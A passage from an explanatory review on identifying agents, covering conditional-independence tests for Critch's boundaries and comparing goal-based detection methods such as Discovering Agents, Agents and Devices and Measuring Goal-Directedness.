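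The theorem applies only when the observer has to take a third, continuous variable into account, which in Critch's formulas is often the boundary. If the boundary has only discrete values, such as heads and tails, she can sort the records by boundary state and test each group separately. She can test the sensor in the coin world this way. Ordinary independence involves no third variable, so she can shuffle one variable and see whether its relation to the other disappears.

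Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves that no test can meet a less demanding standard for false alarms and still eventually detect every leak, even for quite well-behaved probabilities. This standard only requires the rate of false alarms in each leak-free world to settle at the chosen level eventually, which may take much longer in some worlds than in others. Two earlier papers had implied that such a test exists, but their proofs contained errors.

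However, Sutherland also constructs a test that will eventually detect every dependence above a threshold that the observer picks. This suits Critch, who wants boundaries to be only approximate. The threshold is on a scale from 0 to 1 rather than in bits, but the idea is the same. But the test is only guaranteed to work eventually. No matter how many records the observer has, there may be leak-free worlds in which the test still raises far too many false alarms, and she can't tell from the theorem whether she lives in one of them.

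Hidden digits may not be the main problem in practice. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) examines why a popular family of tests often fails on ordinary data. These tests predict each side from the boundary, then check whether the prediction errors on the two sides are related. If the predictions are poor, the errors still contain some of the boundary's own influence, and the test wrongly detects a leak. The observer also has to choose how to measure similarity between boundary states. A good choice is necessary to detect real leaks, but it also tends to cause more false alarms.

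### Assumptions that make the count possible

Statisticians respond to these limits by making assumptions about the world before testing. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists several, including a known formula for the probabilities, a known or well-estimated relation between the boundary and one of the sides, and smoothness. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) adds assumptions about the direction of a relation, for instance that one variable tends to rise when another does.

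Smoothness means that a small change in the boundary's reading only slightly changes the probabilities of what happens on either side. Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, show that under smoothness assumptions an observer can sort the readings into narrow bins and treat the readings in each bin as the same. Smoothness rules out the wall with hidden digits, because two readings that differ only in the twentieth digit must have almost the same effect.

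Most observers would probably accept smoothness for the temperature of an animal's skin. They would have less reason to accept it for a nerve cell, since a tiny difference in voltage can determine whether it fires, and none for software, since a programmer can make a program react to the last digit of a number. Two observers who agree that a boundary is smooth may still disagree about *how* smooth it is, so one may use wider bins than the other and count more bits.

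Shah and Peters offer a test whose assumptions are easier to judge. It predicts the inside and the outside from the boundary, then checks whether the two prediction errors tend to rise and fall together. The test is reliable if the predictions are good enough, which observers can check with familiar methods. But it misses some leaks. For example, if a noise outside makes an animal's heartbeat more irregular without changing its average rate, the errors may not tend to rise and fall together.

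An observer who already knows the relation between the boundary and one side does not need to assume smoothness. For infiltration, this relation is the system's decision rule. An engineer who has a program's source code can run it many times on the recorded values of V, A and P to generate what the program would have done without a leak. She can then check whether the real records are more closely related to the environment than the generated ones. This makes infiltration into a program much easier to test than infiltration into an animal. Exfiltration matters more for AI boxing, but testing it this way requires the corresponding rule for the environment, which nobody knows.

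Locality is the assumption that things directly affect only what is near them. It's probably the easiest assumption for observers to share, because they can base it on ordinary physics. It also reduces their work by letting them ignore distant variables. But the empty places in Pearson's simulation satisfied it as well as the spots did. Locality can help an observer measure a boundary she has already drawn, but not decide where to draw it.

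Observers can test some of these assumptions. If they record a sensor's readings to twice as many digits and the count of bits changes, their bins were too wide. They can't test the assumption that Ann chooses well in the same way, by recording more of her choices. Still, no instrument can read every digit, so a sceptic can always claim that an apparent leak passed through unrecorded digits.

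## Whether a boundary is enough to identify an agent

Even perfect measurements of every boundary would not be enough to tell which things are agents. Hardly anyone would call a granite boulder an agent, but it has a sharper edge than most organisms and will outlast nearly all of them. Almost everything that affects its inside has to pass through its surface, so infiltration and exfiltration are both close to zero.

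A hammer blow destroys the boulder, while a person who survives one heals because her body repairs itself. This is a difference in what the two systems do, not in how well their boundaries separate inside from outside. Requiring a moderate flow of information across the boundary isn't enough to identify an agent either. It would exclude the boulder, which exchanges little with its surroundings, but it would admit a weathervane, which responds to every change in the wind.

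Critch doesn't claim that every boundary encloses an agent. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* avoids the word "agent" because it is about living systems, which Critch thinks are often not very agentic, even when they have preferences in a meaningful sense. In Biehl's working definition, an agent is an entity that is distinct from its surroundings, perceives, acts and has goals. If an agent must have goals, anyone who uses boundaries to find agents will also have to look for preferences.

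### Whether self-preservation is a goal

Critch himself added condition (d), which requires a living system to make decisions that keep it going. The formal version tests only whether some decision rule keeps predicting the system well, so it assumes no utility function.

The boulder passes this test. The rule "stay the same, and slowly take on the temperature of the surface" predicts the state of its interior very well, and the boulder's behavior under the rule never makes the rule fail. If this counts as making decisions, condition (d) doesn't exclude boulders.

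A candle flame passes more convincingly. Wax vapour and oxygen enter through its edge, and heat, light and smoke leave through it. The flame's heat melts and vaporises the wax, and the burning vapour keeps up the heat. If the flame stopped heating the wax, it would soon go out, so its behaviour perpetuates it. Its need for wax doesn't distinguish it from an animal, which also dies without food.

Someone who wants to exclude the flame could require that a system behave as it does *because* this behaviour preserves it. Evolution can provide such a reason without any appeal to desires. Wounds close partly because animals whose wounds closed left more offspring, while no similar history explains why a candle flame melts wax. Observers can investigate evolutionary history regardless of their own preferences, but Critch's formulas don't include it.

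If "because" instead means that the system is trying to survive, then survival is its goal, and a goal is a preference. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* describes agents this way. It says that humans actively minimise leaks, and that a bacterium wants things to enter through its gates and ion channels instead of piercing its membrane. Critch comes close to this when he treats humanity's survival as a preference, though not an arbitrary one.

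The stricter requirement also excludes too much. A chess program plays to win but does nothing to keep itself running. A Pacific salmon swims upstream to spawn and then dies. Both seem to pursue a goal other than their own preservation. So the formal version of condition (d) avoids relying on preferences but counts boulders and flames as agents, while the stricter version excludes them but makes survival the only goal that counts.

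### Testing whether a system responds to consequences

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The definition doesn't depend on survival or a boundary. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent by this test because it would change them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe got wider.

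Their smallest example has a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so it slips the opposite way one time in four. Its choice therefore determines its position (X) only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse gets a utility (U) of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If it chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

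0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

If it chooses left, the chance is only 0.3, so a mouse that wants cheese will go right.

Each variable also has a *mechanism*, which specifies how its value comes about. The three mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese. When the experimenter changes a mechanism, she keeps the change in place over many trials, because a single trial would give the mouse no chance to learn about the change and adapt.

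To recover the graph, she takes two of the six variables, holds the other four fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. If it does, she draws an arrow between them. She repeats this for all 30 ordered pairs. The most informative experiments are those in which the mouse can change its decision rule:

| What the experimenter changes | What the mouse does | What she concludes |
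|---|---|---|
| The cheese is now on the right only 10% of the time | Switches to left | Draw an arrow from the cheese's location to the decision rule |
| The mouse now slips 75% of the time | Switches to left, so that it will slide right | Draw an arrow from the ice to the decision rule |
| The ice changes, but the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese | Does not react | The mouse cares about its position only as a means |
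| The cheese moves, but the mouse's choice no longer affects its position | Does not react | The mouse had reacted to the cheese because of what its choice could achieve |

Kenton and colleagues call the arrow from the cheese to the decision rule *terminal*. An arrow is terminal if the response remains after the experimenter removes everything further downstream, but disappears when the choice no longer has any effect. The arrow from the cheese meets the first requirement because nothing in the example lies downstream of the utility, and the last row of the table shows that it meets the second. The arrow from the ice fails the first requirement.

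The experimenter can now use the terminal arrows to identify the agent. A variable is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow and a utility if its mechanism sends one. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The mouse therefore has one decision, D, and one thing it cares about for its own sake, U. If no mechanism in a system responds to another, the method finds no agents.

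The graph doesn't show whether the mouse wants to find the cheese or avoid it. A mouse that always made the choice least likely to lead to the cheese would respond to the same interventions in the opposite direction, and the experimenter would draw the same graph. So one part of Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, between wanting something and perversely avoiding it, remains after all these experiments.

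### Where the test draws the edge of an agent

The test gives an odd answer for a thermostat. The thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. Similarly, for most systems that learn by trial and error and don't change after training, they conclude that the training process is an agent but the finished system usually isn't. An observer who looked only inside the thermostat's casing would miss the design process, which is the part that adapts.

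The answer also depends on which variables the experimenter gives the method as input. If she leaves out the cheese, she will conclude that the mouse cares about its position as an end in itself. If she leaves out the mouse's choice, the mouse's position will look like the decision. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility is relative to the variables in the model.

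The level of detail can even change the number of agents the method finds. In one example from Kenton and colleagues, a learning system has a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor*, which uses those predictions to choose actions. With separate variables for the critic's predictions and the actor's choices, the method finds two agents that care about different things. With fewer variables, it finds one agent that cares about the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate.

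They also report that the method clearly fails when a robot helps a human and both care about the same outcome. It assigns all their decisions to a single agent, although the human and the robot are physically separate. The proof that the method works excludes such cases by assumption. It also assumes that every agent makes the best possible choice in every situation, and that the experimenter can change any mechanism as she likes. She may come close to that level of control with a small simulation, but not with a person.

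### Comparing goals with mechanical explanations

Other methods identify agents by testing whether a goal explains what a system does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two explanations of the same behaviour. The first is that the system is a device that responds to its inputs by fixed rules, perhaps with some errors. The second is that it is an agent that usually takes the best action towards a goal.

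They start by giving each explanation a probability of one half. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where M_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals under consideration. M_device is the corresponding average over all the devices.

Comparing goal-based and mechanical descriptions distinguishes a falling stone from part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. The part of AlphaGo that proposes moves only reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

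In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it, which allows about 10^14 different sets of rules without errors. An agent heads for one of the balloons. The table gives the surprise in nats, so a lower number means a better explanation:

| What the triangle does | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Better explanation |
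|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with a probability of 92% |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| Makes the same moves, if agents may change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |

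For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the odds are about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. But the last two rows describe the same moves, and the answer changes only because the observer allows for agents that change their minds. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability depends on the observer's assumptions in this way, and call it subjective.

The observer could remove this dependence by considering every possible device instead of only those that suit a grid, but the devices would then include computer programs that plan towards a goal. If she counts only the length of a program, she can describe any agent as a device by adding a planner of fixed length, so the advantage of the agent explanation can never exceed a fixed amount. She could also penalise programs that take a long time to run. But the method doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost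 everything might then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for agents to compensate, but somebody has to decide how large it should be.

Kenton and colleagues object that this method relies only on what a system actually does, so it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent. They also point out that a system with a single yes/no choice behaves so simply that attributing a goal to it can't shorten the description of its behavior.

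Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs. The observer already knows that the triangle and the balloons are separate objects. She can use their method to determine whether an object is an agent, but only after she has found the object and its boundary.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that comes in degrees. It is based on how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that the system pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Unlike Kenton and colleagues' method, it doesn't require anyone to label mechanisms.

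A goal alone doesn't predict how skilfully a system will pursue it. For each level of success, they therefore take the most random behaviour that reaches that level, so that the prediction contains no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of skill. They then choose the level that predicts the system best. The measure is

goal-directedness = E[log π(D | what the system observes)] − log(1/n),

where D is the choice, n is the number of options, and π gives the predicted probabilities. E is the average over what the system actually does.

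Suppose a mouse sees cheese on the left or right, with equal probability, and walks towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives this a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is −0.50 nats. Guessing at random averages −0.69 nats, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that walks at random scores zero.

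In this example, 0.19 nats is also the mutual information between the side the cheese is on and the direction the mouse walks. So an observer can measure a preference by counting bits too, once she has decided which variables to compare. This weakens Critch's contrast, although the number doesn't distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the same as one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases, but the sign wouldn't settle what the mouse wants.

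They tested the measure on a simulated grid, where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As the agent made more random moves, its score fell towards zero, as it should. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at it. But when the observer had to search for a goal, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, as if only those were its goal. A system can therefore get a high score for a goal narrower than the one its designers gave it.

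Suppose that tomorrow's state of the world screens off next week from a system's choices today, meaning that those choices affect next week only through tomorrow's state. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the system will then score at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. This helps an observer detect that the system has goals without waiting a week. But a high score doesn't show whether the system pursues tomorrow's state for its own sake or as a means to something later.

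The measure also has practical limits. The observer must be able to try out different behaviours in the same environment, so a record of what happened isn't enough. If she tests whether a system is directed towards its own actions, almost any system passes. A language model that always gives the same answer to the same question would get the maximum score for being directed towards producing exactly that text. If she leaves out the variable that the system is actually directed towards, the score may be far too low.

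### Objections to measuring goals

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system. In one of their versions of the mouse example, the cheese becomes a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. They think that whether the mouse then counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the observer models the situation. But if every move leads to the same utility, MacDermott and colleagues' definition clearly gives a score of zero, because assuming the mouse has that goal predicts its moves no better than assuming it moves at random.

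The argument about detail is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow, or to stop being hungry. An experimenter can tell some of these goals apart, for instance by offering white cheese and a yellow sponge. But she can always describe a goal in more detail, so her experiments will never distinguish all the descriptions.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that move at the same moment, where each mouse's best move depends on the other's. For the methods that can handle this case, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, which Rajcic and Søgaard regard as a sign that the models are inadequate. This is a practical obstacle in a company or a city, where nearly every agent reacts to others, but a fact isn't less objective because it takes a long time to compute.

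Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside systems. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then tested whether another program could tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They infer that networks don't encode goals directly, though they concede that the program may have been unsuitable. Running each network on both tasks would probably reveal which one it had learned, so the result casts doubt on this way of finding goals but not on whether the networks have them.

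Everitt and colleagues (2025) propose a method that tries to separate what a language model can do from what it is willing to do. The method first estimates the model's abilities in controlled tasks, then calculates the best result the model could achieve with them on a larger task and compares this with its actual behaviour. A weak model that makes full use of its abilities can therefore score higher than a capable one that doesn't. Someone still has to specify the larger task, so the method measures commitment to a known goal and doesn't search for unknown ones.

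### Boundaries first or goals first

An observer who looks for boundaries first assumes a factoring, a history distribution and a time step, and also that agents are among the things with unusually good boundaries. She then looks for preferences that fit what a boundary encloses. An observer who looks for goals first assumes a list of possible decisions and outcomes, and she usually needs to experiment. She then hopes to find the agent's boundary by seeing what pursues the goal.

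These two observers make different mistakes. If the first observer finds a rock, looking for preferences won't correct her, because some preference fits any behaviour. She can always say that the rock wants to stay where it is. The second observer will reject the rock if she uses Kenton and colleagues' test. With MacDermott and colleagues' measure, her answer depends on which options she lists. If she lists only "stay", the rock scores zero. If she adds "roll left" and "roll right", the rock still always stays, so it gets the maximum score for wanting to be where it is.

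Looking for boundaries first picks out a thermostat's casing, which is a reasonable place to start but omits the heater, the room and the designers. Methods that look for goals first disagree about the thermostat. A working one gets the highest possible score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, because keeping the room near the set temperature predicts everything it does. Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in treating it as a borderline case, since "if it's cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room at 20°C". Kenton and colleagues say that it isn't an agent unless we include its designers. Three observers could therefore agree on everything a thermostat does and still disagree about whether it is an agent, because they define the term differently.

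An ant colony is a harder case for the boundaries-first observer. Each ant has a clear boundary, but the observer can also treat all the ants of a colony as one system, with their insides as V and their senses as P. If no influence bypasses any ant's boundary, none will bypass the boundary of the group. But the same is true of a hundred ants taken from ten different colonies. Infiltration and exfiltration will be zero for both groups, so she can't use them to tell which ants belong together.

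The goals-first observer can block the colony's trail to some sugar and see whether the ants find another trail. If all the ants contribute to a shared outcome, Kenton and colleagues' method will probably assign their decisions to one agent. A biologist may want the ants merged this way, but the same merging is a mistake for the human and the robot, and the method cannot distinguish the two cases.

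Both observers have difficulty identifying companies. A group of employees from ten companies can have as good a boundary as the staff of one, so an observer can't tell who works for whom by counting leaks. If the goals-first observer includes only prices and profits in her model, she finds one agent, which changes its prices when customers change. If she includes each salesperson's choices and bonus, she finds many. She can't tell from either model whether a contractor who advised on the price is part of the company.

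This last problem affects goals-first methods in general, which connect decisions to outcomes but don't identify what is inside the agent. The mouse's graph contains its choice, its position and the cheese, but not its heart or brain. Such a graph is enough to predict where the mouse will go. But protecting the mouse from a virus, or confining an AI system to a box, requires knowing what lies inside the boundary.

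The two searches can still help each other. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests using causal experiments like those in *Discovering Agents* to find the boundaries of people whom an AI system should respect. Its author asked a member of the research group behind these methods whether the methods could find agents in the real world, and remembers the answer as roughly "possibly". The main obstacle is the number of experiments. A thousand variables and their mechanisms form almost four million ordered pairs, and each pair may need testing under many settings of the other variables.

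Measuring boundaries first could shorten this list by suggesting which variables might be a system's actions and which lie outside it. These suggestions don't have to be reliable. If a boundary picks out a rock, the experimenter can change the consequences of what the rock does and see that it doesn't adapt. But she still needs another way to find colonies and companies, since their boundaries don't distinguish them from arbitrary groups of ants or people.
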